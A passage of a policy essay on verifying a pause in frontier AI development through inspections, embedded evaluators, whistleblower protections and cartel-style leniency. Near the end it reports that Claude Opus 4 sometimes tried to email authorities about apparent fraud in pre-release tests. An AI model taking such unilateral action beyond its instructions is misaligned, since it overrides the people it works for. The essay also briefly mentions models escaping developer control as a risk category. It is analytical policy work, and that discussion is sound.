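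Such a rule would restrict how armies use AI without limiting how fast companies develop it. Each state would also give up little by agreeing to it, since generals have their own reasons to keep control of their weapons. This fits Amodei's ranking, which puts limits on dangerous uses well ahead of limits on speed.

The United States is meanwhile using export controls to slow China without its consent. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. The controls might give the United States more time to respond if China broke a future pause, because China would be short of compute. But they also give China a reason to refuse any pause that would lock in its disadvantage. AsiaOne reports that Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20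 summit in Miami, and that tariffs are the main unfinished business.

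## What outsiders can see of private and state AI programmes

If two governments agreed to a pause that no court would enforce, each would need to be able to tell when the other had resumed work. Companies would need to know the same about their competitors. A programme's observability is how much outsiders can find out, with or without its owner's help, about whether it exists, how large it is and what it is achieving. A programme can be obvious in one of these respects and well hidden in another. What it is achieving is usually the hardest to see and matters most during a pause. The data centres would still be serving customers, and a party would break the agreement by also using them for the work it had agreed to pause.

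### Signals from a company and from a state

| | Commercial lab | State programme |
|---|---|---|
| Does it exist? | Obvious, because it needs customers and recruits openly | A classified budget and closed sites can hide it |
| How large is it? | Securities filings, suppliers' accounts and power permits give a fair idea | Satellites can measure big sites, but captive suppliers, which work only for the state, publish little |
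| What is it achieving? | Customers and independent testers can try each product it releases | Outsiders may learn nothing until the state uses the result |

Outsiders can detect some activity that a company would rather not reveal, without needing its cooperation. In 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal charity, published thermal images of a Memphis data centre owned by Elon Musk's AI company. The images showed 33 gas turbines giving off heat, although the company had applied for a permit for only 15. A state can put a similar site on a military base and close the airspace, but satellites would still detect the buildings and the heat.

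Companies become much harder to observe when they keep their best models for their own staff. Customers cannot test an unreleased model, and it has no sales of its own for investors to read about. Outsiders can still tell from chip purchases, power use and job advertisements that the company is doing a lot of work, but not what that work is.

Unreleased models have already changed estimates of how fast AI is improving. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at its old rate. Recent internal models make that argument untenable. Including them raised the estimated speed of progress from about 1.7 times the earlier rate to about 1.9 times. A pause on recursive self-improvement would restrict internal models like these, since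 a company can use an unreleased model to build its successor.

### Why states refuse inspectors

Inspectors could look inside these programmes, but states rarely let them. Coe and Vaynman (2019) offer an explanation in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*.

1. Building weapons is expensive, so rivals could both gain by agreeing to build fewer.
2. Each could gain more by building them secretly, so an agreement holds only if the other side is likely enough to notice. This is the transparency requirement.
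3. Spies and satellites sometimes see enough. If they don't, a state can prove that it is complying by admitting inspectors, who could detect any violation if they had enough access.
4. Inspectors also learn other things, such as how a base is defended. If they learn too much, their government would do better to attack or to build more weapons than to keep the agreement. This is the security requirement.
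5. An agreement is therefore possible only if the least access that would reveal cheating is no more than the most access a state can safely grant.

The second step has a formula behind it. Leaving out a small discount for delay, a state complies if

chance that cheating comes to light × reward for complying ≥ chance that cheating succeeds × gain from success − cost of trying.

Cheating comes to light if the rival spots the project or if the project succeeds, since a finished weapon is assumed to be obvious. As a made-up example, suppose the reward for complying, which is lost if cheating comes to light, is worth 10, success is worth 30 and trying costs 1. If a secret project has a 10% chance of succeeding in a given period, an 11% chance of spotting it before it succeeds is enough to deter it. If the chance of success doubles to 20%, the rival needs a 38% chance of spotting it. AI that speeds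 up AI research would raise the chance of success in this way, so inspectors would need more access as companies came closer to recursive self-improvement.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth step. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed only whether a state was cheating, an agreement would be possible however tempting it was to cheat. A cheating state that inspectors caught immediately would gain no more than it would have without an agreement, and it would lose the agreement's savings.

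Their historical cases fit this fairly well. Between the world wars the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards where spies could count them. They failed to limit armies and aircraft, which only inspectors could check. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have exposed what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

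Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors. Saddam Hussein had reason to fear inspections because the office that had hidden the weapons also guarded him, the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, and the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq still had weapons. A government that turned away AI inspectors would invite the same suspicion, whether or not it was breaking a pause.

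The treaty on intermediate-range missiles is the best test because the weapons and rivals stayed the same while the inspections changed. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then realized it could not safely accept them itself. The treaty signed in 1987 gave inspectors continuous access to only one missile factory on each side. A sensor there could detect whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles. The comparison is imperfect because Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power in the meantime and had other reasons to want a deal.

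Someone inspecting a country's AI programme might learn how it trains its models, what its armed forces use them for, and how to steal or disable them. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) assesses this problem using two tests from *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023). Arms control is easiest when inspectors can tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones, and when the technology is not integrated throughout a country's army and economy. AI in general fails both tests. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that a project to build superintelligence could pass them, because it would need the very largest data centres, and a state could keep those separate from the chips its military relies on.

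That is plausible for a purpose-built site but less so for a frontier company, which can serve customers and train models on the same chips. Governments would have to separate the two kinds of work before inspectors arrived.

### Trade secrets and neutral auditors

Companies also have secrets to protect, although they don't face military attack by competitors. If an inspection revealed a better training method, a rival might break the pause to use it, just as a state might attack instead of keeping a treaty.

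Confidentiality duties make this conflict milder for companies. An American company can have an inspector sign a confidentiality agreement and sue if the inspector breaks it. Stealing trade secrets is also a federal crime. If a government's secrets leak through a foreign inspector, it can expel the inspector but has no court where it can recover the loss.

Companies and states could both use a neutral auditor who sees everything and reports only whether each party is complying. Coe and Vaynman accept that this would, in principle, remove the conflict between verification and secrecy. Competing companies would also avoid the antitrust risk of showing each other their plans. In practice, every party has to trust the auditor to be competent and to keep its secrets. Companies already trust accounting firms that also see their competitors' books. The United States and China would have more trouble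 agreeing on an auditor, since each would worry about who the auditor's staff really worked for.

If an auditor reports only a verdict, rivals have no evidence to check and would have to rely on one organization's judgment when deciding whether to end their own pause.

### What governments would check

Most proposals for verification between states start with chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory, because so few companies make them, rather than hoping to find secret data centres. Each state would declare the chips it has and where they are. Inspectors would visit the data centres, count the chips and install cameras to confirm that none leave. Governments could start immediately if they were willing to let the inspectors in.

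Counting chips shows how much compute a state has but not how the state uses it. For that, Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of its work and inspectors check samples, for example by rerunning some of the jobs at a site both sides trust. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days (these figures are also made up). If inspectors can account for 7 million chip-hours and a banned training run would need a million, the 200,000 unexplained chip-hours are too few for such a run. The inspectors would then add up the unexplained chip-hours at the country's other sites.

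Aarne and Petrie would add an international register of chip factories, advanced chips and data centres. National intelligence agencies would report anything missing from the register to an international body, much as they do now with nuclear technology. Interviews with researchers could help show what a programme is working on.

Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that the great majority of their verification methods needed years of development, although physical access could often make up for missing technology. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) studied three types of nuclear agreement and concluded that, with enough preparation, checking AI hardware need not be harder than problems nuclear inspectors have already managed. The preparations include developing inspection methods that protect secrets and building a partial system that governments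 could quickly extend once they had the will.

Military sites may be the hardest to inspect. Barnett notes that states may hold many AI chips in sensitive military data centres and may refuse to let anyone count them. They may also refuse access to classified research. Refusal is a problem even if a site contains nothing forbidden, because rivals need to be convinced that it doesn't.

How good verification must be depends on what each side expects to gain by cheating. In *The Manhattan Trap*, racing is so dangerous that a state would rather hold back if its rival does. Both states get 10 if they both hold back and 1 if they both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will too, so even poor verification would be enough. But in Gan's model, where a state gains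 by cheating on a rival that complies, inspectors need a 32% chance of catching the cheating in time. Governments that see AI as a prize to win will demand better verification than governments that mainly fear it.

### The first embedded evaluators

Companies have let outsiders see more of their AI programmes than states have. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had begun to receive employee-like access. Anthropic was carrying out a promise it made in September. The White House Accord also commits companies to using outside auditors or evaluators. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees have desks and equipment at Anthropic and can use much the same internal tools as the company's risk assessors.

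Anthropic cannot stop METR from publishing its findings, but it can require redactions in categories fixed beforehand, and it decides whether a passage belongs in one. These terms are better than the ones METR had before. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on an internal report, and Anthropic could have blocked its publication, although it asked for no redactions.

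Anthropic is also using SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. METR took no payment for its November assessment. Accenture has had a large commercial partnership with Anthropic since December 2025, so its independence is easier to question than METR's.

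Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes that November assessment, the first real test of what such access can reveal. Over eleven weeks from August 12, METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people held some fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

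The estimate is rough, and METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. The main measurement, an index combining scores on many benchmarks, gave 1.9 for Anthropic's models but 1.4 when METR included models from every developer.

Readers cannot check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a commercial version of the conflict between transparency and security. The reason may well be sincere, since publishing a faster way to build AI would work against slowing it down. METR had the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and to indicate which kinds of evidence were missing, so readers at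 least know how much they are taking on trust.

The evaluators still learned something the public could not. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

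METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public learned this on November 5, almost four months later. An assessment that took this long would arrive after Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days had ended. An evaluator watching for a breach could presumably report one much sooner than an evaluator writing a full assessment.

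METR's wide range shows why a speed limit would be harder to check than a full pause. If an agreement let companies improve their models at no more than 1.5 times the old rate, METR's best guess of 2 would put Anthropic over the limit. But its range runs from 1.3 to 3, so Anthropic could plausibly deny a breach.

Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks people talk about verification as if the science were further along than it is. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies do not yet make standardized claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute, and that nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Evaluators therefore have to rely on judgment that outsiders cannot examine. This objection applies mainly to agreements that depend on how dangerous a model is, since inspectors can count chips without knowing that.

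A government can also legally compel a company to disclose what it doesn't share voluntarily, but no foreign legislature could compel the Chinese or American government to do so. Mowshowitz, for example, supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic to obtain the redacted evidence.

### A state-backed company

Chinese AI companies show how much a government can change what outsiders see of a private business. Zhipu, a Beijing company with local-government funds among its investors, had to publish its revenue, losses and research spending to list its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Those accounts would not necessarily reveal what it does for the state or what compute the state might lend it. A year before the listing, the United States had put Zhipu on an export blacklist, alleging that it was helping to modernize the Chinese military.

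A government can also forbid a company to cooperate. For years China kept American regulators from inspecting the auditors of Chinese companies listed in New York, partly on grounds of state secrecy. It agreed to inspections in August 2022, after Congress passed a law threatening to remove those companies from American exchanges. The threat worked because the companies wanted American investors. A company that got its money and chips from its own government would have much less reason to care about such a threat.

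The same could happen in the United States. If the government classified a company's most advanced work, embedded evaluators could continue only with the government's permission, and to an observer in Beijing the company would be part of a state programme. How much outsiders can see therefore depends less on who owns a programme than on whether customers, investors and courts can still demand information.

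### Two large secret programmes

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed about 130,000 people at its peak and cost about $2 billion. One of its factories at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, was half a mile long. The government hid the project's purpose from most of Congress and nearly all of the workers, and Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president in 1945. Germany never discovered how large it was.

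The Soviet Union learned of the Manhattan Project mostly from spies. But in 1942 the physicist Georgy Flyorov also noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin about it. Barnett thinks a secret AI project might be exposed in a similar way, because so few researchers can advance the frontier that others might notice if a government recruited them. A lack of publications would be a weaker clue now, because AI companies already keep many of their methods secret for commercial reasons.

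A large site would be harder to hide today than in 1945, when there were no satellites. A building half a mile long would almost certainly show up in satellite images now. But the Soviet biological weapons programme stayed largely hidden from satellites, even though it employed about 60,000 people by some estimates. Its cover was vaccine production, and its laboratories and fermenters looked much like those of a vaccine industry. In January 1991, after a defector had described the programme, British and American experts visited four of its sites. They saw equipment that made little sense for vaccines, which Soviet officials said was for defence against disease and biological attack. Russia admitted in 1992 that the programme had been developing weapons.

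A data centre for training frontier models resembles Oak Ridge from the outside, since it is huge, gives off a lot of heat and uses a lot of power. As with the vaccine plants, it is hard to tell what the site is being used for, because the chips look the same whether they are answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model. Satellites could therefore help catch a state that built a new site during a pause, but would be much less useful against one that misused a known site.

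## Insiders who report: company whistleblowers and state secrecy

Satellites can show that a data centre is busy, but an engineer there may know that it is training a forbidden model. A whistleblower is an insider who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone who might stop it. A leaker also discloses secrets without permission, usually to journalists, but may do so only to embarrass a colleague. A spy covertly passes secrets to a rival. The label depends partly on who applies it, since a government caught breaking a treaty will probably call the whistleblower a spy.

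Someone who resigns in protest may reveal nothing. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that researchers who worked on safeguards at leading AI companies publicly quit within days of one another in February 2026. A Lawfare article about earlier departures from OpenAI points out that people who fear dangerous AI may give up their best position for raising the alarm when they leave. During a pause, a resignation might make rivals suspicious without showing them what the company was doing.

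To expose a broken pause, an insider has to know about the work and have good reason to think it breaks the agreement. The insider also needs a safe way to report it, a recipient with the power to act, and protection from retaliation. If each of these five conditions held 80% of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold only about a third of the time.

Many engineers at a frontier company would probably notice a large secret training run, because it would tie up chips they wanted for their own work. Under a full pause, seeing the run would be enough to show a breach. If the agreement instead allowed 5% of compute for capability research, an engineer who saw one run would not know whether the company had exceeded its limit.

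### What the law protects in California, Europe and Washington

California's SB 53 protects two groups of employees differently. Any employee of a frontier developer can report a violation of the law, including of SB 53 itself. Only those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" can also report a danger that breaks no law, and it has to be catastrophic. By the definition on the legal website FindLaw, that means a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. A model must also contribute to it in one of three ways:

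- by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight
- by escaping the control of its developer or user

These safety employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the authority to investigate. The largest developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel, update the person who reported every month and report to directors every quarter. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person anyway, according to the text on FindLaw.

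SB 53 has gaps that matter for a pause. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal think tank LawAI, notes that the law does not cover contractors or expressly protect anyone who goes public. *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, from San Francisco Public Press, reports that early drafts covered contractors and board members, but legislators narrowed the bill before passing it. The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating, although the employee can also sue for damages. Outside evaluators get no protection either, so SB 53 would not stop a company from ending an embedded evaluator's access in response to a report.

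European law protects more people. Koivula and Koch's guide to the EU's Whistleblowing Directive lists contractors, suppliers, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. Since August 2, 2026, the directive has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act, though some countries may be slow to update their own laws. Whistleblowers can choose whether to go first to their company or to the authorities. They can also go public if neither responds properly, or immediately if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger.

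The EU's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act against makers of general-purpose models, accepts anonymous reports in any EU language. It can ask follow-up questions through a secure inbox without learning who sent the report, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The office should report back on what it has done within three months, or six in exceptional cases, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. Amodei's proposed waiting period could be over by then.

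The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a support group, warns that the directive protects people from retaliation only if their contracts fall under EU law, and most frontier researchers work in the United States. Koivula and Koch also think it is unclear whether a risk that arises only from a company's internal use of a model would count, and a company breaking a pause on recursive self-improvement would be using its models internally.

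The United States has no comparable federal law for AI. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bipartisan Senate bill introduced by Republican Chuck Grassley, would protect employees and contractors who report violations of federal law involving AI. It would also protect those who report that a company failed to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Whistleblowers could go to regulators, Congress or their managers. Those who suffered retaliation could win reinstatement and double back pay, and no employment contract could waive these rights.

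The bill was still in committee in June 2026, more than a year after Grassley introduced it, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*. That month Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) considered this amendment the best chance of a vote. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026). The whistleblower protections do not appear to have become law by early December.

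### OpenAI's exit agreements and the firings of 2026

OpenAI used to ask departing employees to promise never to criticize it. In 2024 the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused, risking nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. After journalists reported the practice, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's earned shares and released most former employees from the promise.

That June, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public. They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from speaking and that ordinary whistleblower laws were little help, because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. Platformer noted in *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* that they gave few details, as one would expect if the agreements did stop them from speaking. SB 53 and Grassley's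 bill restrict contracts that silence employees.

Another confidentiality dispute arose in the fall of 2026, when OpenAI fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang two days after it promised outside evaluation by signing the White House Accord. OpenAI accused them of mishandling sensitive information and called this a breach of trust, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The three say they never shared confidential information outside the company.

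OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' phones and found disappearing messages in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the nonprofit Redwood Research (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). Korbak had been a contact for one of the outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face breach, according to Koch (2026, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*). Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organizations. Koch, who helps AI whistleblowers for a living, takes the researchers' side, but the public evidence does not settle who is right.

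Even if OpenAI is right, employees at every frontier company have learned that they can lose their jobs over contact with outsiders. That could weaken embedded evaluation, since evaluators learn much of what they know by talking to staff. Neither SB 53 nor Grassley's bill lists evaluators among the people to whom an employee may safely report a danger.

Reporting internally may be safer but may achieve nothing. In an October letter that Constantin describes, twenty House Democrats cited a *New York Times* report that, months before the Hugging Face breach, two OpenAI employees had warned executives about poor monitoring of the newest models. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. They had the power to act but also a commercial reason not to, and executives who had decided to break a pause would have an even stronger reason to ignore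 a warning about it.

### When breaking a pause breaks no law

A company that breaks a private pause agreement may not be breaking any law, so an employee who reports it may have no protection. The pacing framework that Bores and colleagues asked companies to negotiate would be a private agreement, so it would have this problem. Whether the employee was protected would depend on what else the company had done.

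| What the employee reports | SB 53 | EU directive | Grassley's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company is secretly breaking a private pause | No | No | No |
| It also says publicly that it is keeping the pause | Probably, for a large developer | Perhaps, if it told the AI Office the same | Perhaps, if it deceived customers |
| Its published safety framework requires the pause | Yes, for a large developer | Perhaps | No |
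| The work is dangerous in itself | Safety staff only, if the risk is catastrophic | Only if it breaches EU law | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific |
| A statute required the pause | Yes | Only if it is EU law | Yes, if it is federal law |

SB 53 offers the best way around the gap. It requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish and prohibits materially false statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. If companies wrote the terms of a pause into their frameworks, any of their employees could report a breach as a violation of the law. A company could still rewrite its framework before breaking the terms, but it would have to publish a justification, so its rivals would at least see the change.

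Danger is a much less reliable basis for a report. A secret training run might look no riskier than the company's runs before the pause. An employee might reasonably fear that the run would restart a race between companies, but a court could find that threat too indirect to be a "specific" danger.

The Criminal Antitrust Anti-Retaliation Act of 2020 protects employees who report criminal antitrust violations to the federal government. An employee who reported the pause agreement itself as an illegal cartel might therefore have more protection than one who reported that the company was breaking the agreement.

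### Reporting on one's own government

Someone inside a secret state programme may not know that it violates a treaty. Governments divide secret work so that few people understand the whole, and they can tell those people that the work is defensive or that the enemy is cheating too. An insider who does recognise the violation may have nobody to report it to, because the government that would normally investigate is the one breaking the treaty.

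American intelligence employees can take complaints to an inspector general or to Congress, but giving classified evidence to foreign inspectors would be a crime. An inspector general also found that the National Security Agency's secrecy agreements omit provisions on whistleblower rights (Wagner 2026, *NSA's non-disclosure agreements lack whistleblower-rights provisions*). The laws that protect company employees have exceptions for state work. SB 53 excludes risks from lawful federal activity, and the EU directive excludes national security matters. If a government took over a company's secret research, an engineer could lose protection while doing the same job.

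Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear site, secretly photographed an underground plant that made plutonium for bombs. Israel had hidden the plant for about twenty years, even from American officials who visited the site in the 1960s. *The Sunday Times* published Vanunu's account in October 1986, and experts it consulted estimated that Israel had enough material for 100 to 200 warheads. Before the story appeared, Israeli agents lured him to Rome and abducted him. He served 18 years in prison for treason and espionage, more than 11 of them in solitary confinement. Israel had never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so he had exposed no breach of it, and Israel kept its weapons.

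Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Leningrad institute in the Soviet biological weapons programme, exposed the programme when he defected during a trip to Paris in 1989. He told British intelligence that the Soviet Union was turning plague and other diseases into weapons. It had been violating the Biological Weapons Convention for more than 14 years. Britain and the United States pressed Mikhail Gorbachev in private, which led to the 1991 inspections and Russia's later admission. But Russia never let foreign inspectors into its military biological laboratories, so they could not confirm that all the work had stopped. Pasechnik lived safely in Britain until he died in 2001.

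The third disclosure came from an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran. In August 2002 it revealed a secret nuclear site at Natanz, where construction had begun about two years earlier. The group called it a fuel plant, but analysts used satellite images to identify it as a uranium enrichment site. Nobody has established whether the information came from Iranian insiders or a foreign intelligence service, so it may not have been whistleblowing. International inspectors visited in February 2003 and later found that Iran had hidden other enrichment work for 18 years. Iran suspended enrichment that year but resumed it in 2006, and the Security Council then imposed sanctions.

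Iran argued that building Natanz had not itself broken any rule, because its agreement with the inspectors required it to declare a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. An AI treaty could leave a similar gap if it banned training runs but not building a secret data centre for them.

Pasechnik and the Iranian exiles reached governments or inspectors who were able and willing to act, but Vanunu went to a newspaper, and Israel's main ally had little wish to punish Israel. All three disclosures would have come too late for an AI pause, since a cheating state in Gan's model can catch up within a year. These cases may not be typical, because historians cannot count the programmes that nobody exposed.

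### A citizen's duty to report

The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project in 1944 after learning that Germany was not building a bomb, but he kept the project secret. In *Societal Verification* (1993), an essay on policing a world without nuclear weapons, he proposed that a disarmament treaty should require every member state to pass a law giving citizens both the right and the duty to report violations to an international authority. Someone like Vanunu would then be obeying the law of his own country. For an AI pause, the duty would apply to researchers, chip technicians and data centre staff.

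The most serious objection is that a government willing to break the treaty would also ignore the law protecting informants. Citizens of an authoritarian state would know this and stay silent, while those of a freer country might speak, so the freer country's violations would be easier to detect. Washington could reasonably expect such a clause to expose more about American programmes than about Chinese ones. Many citizens would also regard reporting to foreigners as betrayal, even if it were legal.

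Informants could be harder for a state to accept than inspectors. A government can negotiate what an inspector sees, but it cannot control what an informant copies, which might include military secrets unrelated to the pause. A rival's intelligence service could also plant false reports. A treaty could limit the harm from false reports by letting a report trigger an inspection but not end the pause.

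Rotblat's proposal can work even if most citizens are not brave enough to report violations. A government planning to cheat cannot know which of its staff will talk, so if enough people know the secret, even a small increase in each person's willingness to report it can deter the government.

### Fewer people who could report

Automated research reduces the number of people who know. If witnesses decide independently, the chance that at least one reports is

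1 − (1 − chance that each reports)<sup>number of witnesses</sup>.

Suppose each person who knows about a breach has a 1% chance of reporting it (an invented figure). With 200 witnesses, the chance of at least one report is 87%. If AI systems do most of the work and only 20 people know, it falls to 18%. Each of the 20 would need to be almost ten times as likely to report to bring the chance back to 87%.

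Each person's chance of reporting would probably be lower for states, because they can choose people for their loyalty, watch them and imprison those who talk. If that chance were 0.1%, 200 witnesses would give an 18% chance of at least one report, and 20 would give 2%. In Gan's model, a 32% chance of detection deters a state. Witnesses alone could provide that if there were 39 of them at 1% each, or 386 at 0.1%, and they reported early enough.

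Having fewer witnesses also makes each one less likely to report. LawAI warns that companies can probably identify an anonymous whistleblower when few people have access to the channel. One report may encourage other witnesses to come forward, but a firing may silence a whole team.

Companies have already automated much of the relevant work, including most of Anthropic's coding, although people still direct and review it. A secret programme would also need builders, electricians and chip technicians, who could report a hidden data centre. But if the programme used a data centre that was allowed to serve customers, most of these workers would notice nothing wrong.

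AI systems might report violations themselves. In tests before its release in 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to email the authorities about apparent fraud. A company or state that planned to cheat could train its models not to do this, or keep them off the internet. A safer rule would require that a minimum number of people, including some the company or state could not dismiss, can always see what each large group of chips is running.

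## Immunity and rewards for those who expose a breach

People who can see a secret training run also need a reason to report it. Competition authorities have the same problem with cartels, whose members know about the scheme and profit from keeping quiet. Their main solution is leniency, which means immunity or a reduced penalty for a member who reports the scheme. In the United States, only the first company to confess escapes prosecution, so each member has to worry that another will confess first.

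### When confessing pays

A cartel member that stays silent keeps its future profits if nobody exposes the cartel. If somebody does, it loses those profits and pays a fine. A member that confesses first also gives up the profits, but it pays no fine and may receive a reward. Confessing therefore pays if

reward + chance of exposure × fine > chance of staying hidden × future profits from the cartel.

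Suppose two companies each expect another $100 million from their cartel and face a fine of $200 million (these figures are made up). The authority has a 10% chance of finding the cartel by itself. If the companies trust each other completely, confessing saves an expected $20 million in fines but gives up an expected $90 million in profits, so both stay silent. But both can calculate that confessing is the better choice once the total chance of exposure passes one in three. Either company reaches that point when it thinks the other is about 26% likely to confess.

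A reward can break up the cartel even if the companies trust each other. In this example, any reward over $70 million would be enough, and paying the informant its partner's $200 million fine would far exceed that.

### How leniency can make an offence cheaper

Leniency can also encourage companies to break the law. *Leniency programs and cartel prosecution* (Motta and Polo, 2003) models an antitrust authority that reduces the fine for every company that cooperates. The members of a cartel can therefore agree in advance that they will all confess as soon as the authority investigates, pay the reduced fines and start colluding again.

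Suppose the authority has a 20% chance of opening an investigation and a 50% chance of then proving its case. With a fine of $200 million, each silent member expects to pay $20 million. If the authority cuts the fine to $40 million for anyone who confesses, each expects to pay only $8 million, which makes it cheaper to join the cartel.

Motta and Polo still favour leniency for an authority that lacks the resources to prevent collusion altogether. Confessions interrupt the collusion and shorten investigations, which frees staff to look at other industries. They also find that leniency has to remain available after an investigation opens, because the investigation gives companies a new reason to confess. Nobody confesses if the authority has so few resources that it would probably fail to prove its case, so an AI regulator would need inspectors even if it offered leniency.

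A bolder scheme would give the first informant all the fines the other cartel members pay. Spagnolo shows in *Divide et Impera* that such a reward could in theory deter cartels completely with finite fines. Motta and Polo thought it politically unfeasible to reward companies that had broken the law.

### Evidence from cartels

Nobody can count the cartels that authorities miss, so more convictions might mean better detection or just more cartels. The economist Nathan Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, dealt with this by modelling how cartels form and end. He applied the model to all the American criminal charges against cartels over a 20-year period that included the 1993 reform, which made leniency much easier to get. Discoveries should jump soon after leniency begins if it exposes existing cartels, then fall if it also deters new ones, because there are fewer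 left to find. Miller's tests were consistent with both effects, though heavier fines in the 1990s may also have helped.

The European evidence is weaker. *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2008) cites a study by Brenner that found no significant increase in deterrence after the EU introduced leniency in 1996. That programme promised companies that confessed early a 75% to 100% cut in their fines, so they could not be sure of paying nothing.

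In an experiment by Bigoni and colleagues, 390 people in Stockholm and Rome acted as companies and earned real money. They played in pairs and chose prices from 0 to 12. When both charged the competitive price of 3, each earned 100 points a round, and when both charged 9, each earned 180. A player who broke an agreement on 9 by charging 7 earned 296 and left the partner with 20.

Two players formed a cartel by agreeing to discuss prices. An authority then had a 10% chance in each round of detecting the cartel and fining both players 200 points, except in the version without enforcement. Players could also report the cartel, either secretly when they set their price or openly after seeing their partner's price.

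| Version | Result for a player who reports alone | Share of the time pairs had a cartel | Chance per round of a player reporting a cartel | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | Cannot report | 96% | None | 4.9 |
| Fines only | Pays the full fine | 58% | 9% | 5.3 |
| Leniency | Pays nothing | 26% | 51% | 4.8 |
| Reward | Receives the partner's fine | 23% | 94% | 4.0 |

Leniency more than halved the time pairs spent in cartels compared with fines alone. But average prices were not clearly lower than in the version without enforcement, because the surviving cartels charged more and their members cheated less often. Players seem to have expected a secret report to end cooperation for good, and pairs did almost never form another cartel after one player had cheated and reported. Under fines alone, nearly 40% of convicted cartels re-formed immediately.

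Fines without leniency raised prices. When only their partner had cheated, players reported the cartel about 29% of the time, even though they also had to pay the full fine. The threat of being reported helped keep cartels together. In a version without the option to report, which the researchers ran only in Rome, the average cartel price was 3.6, compared with 5.0 in Rome under fines without leniency.

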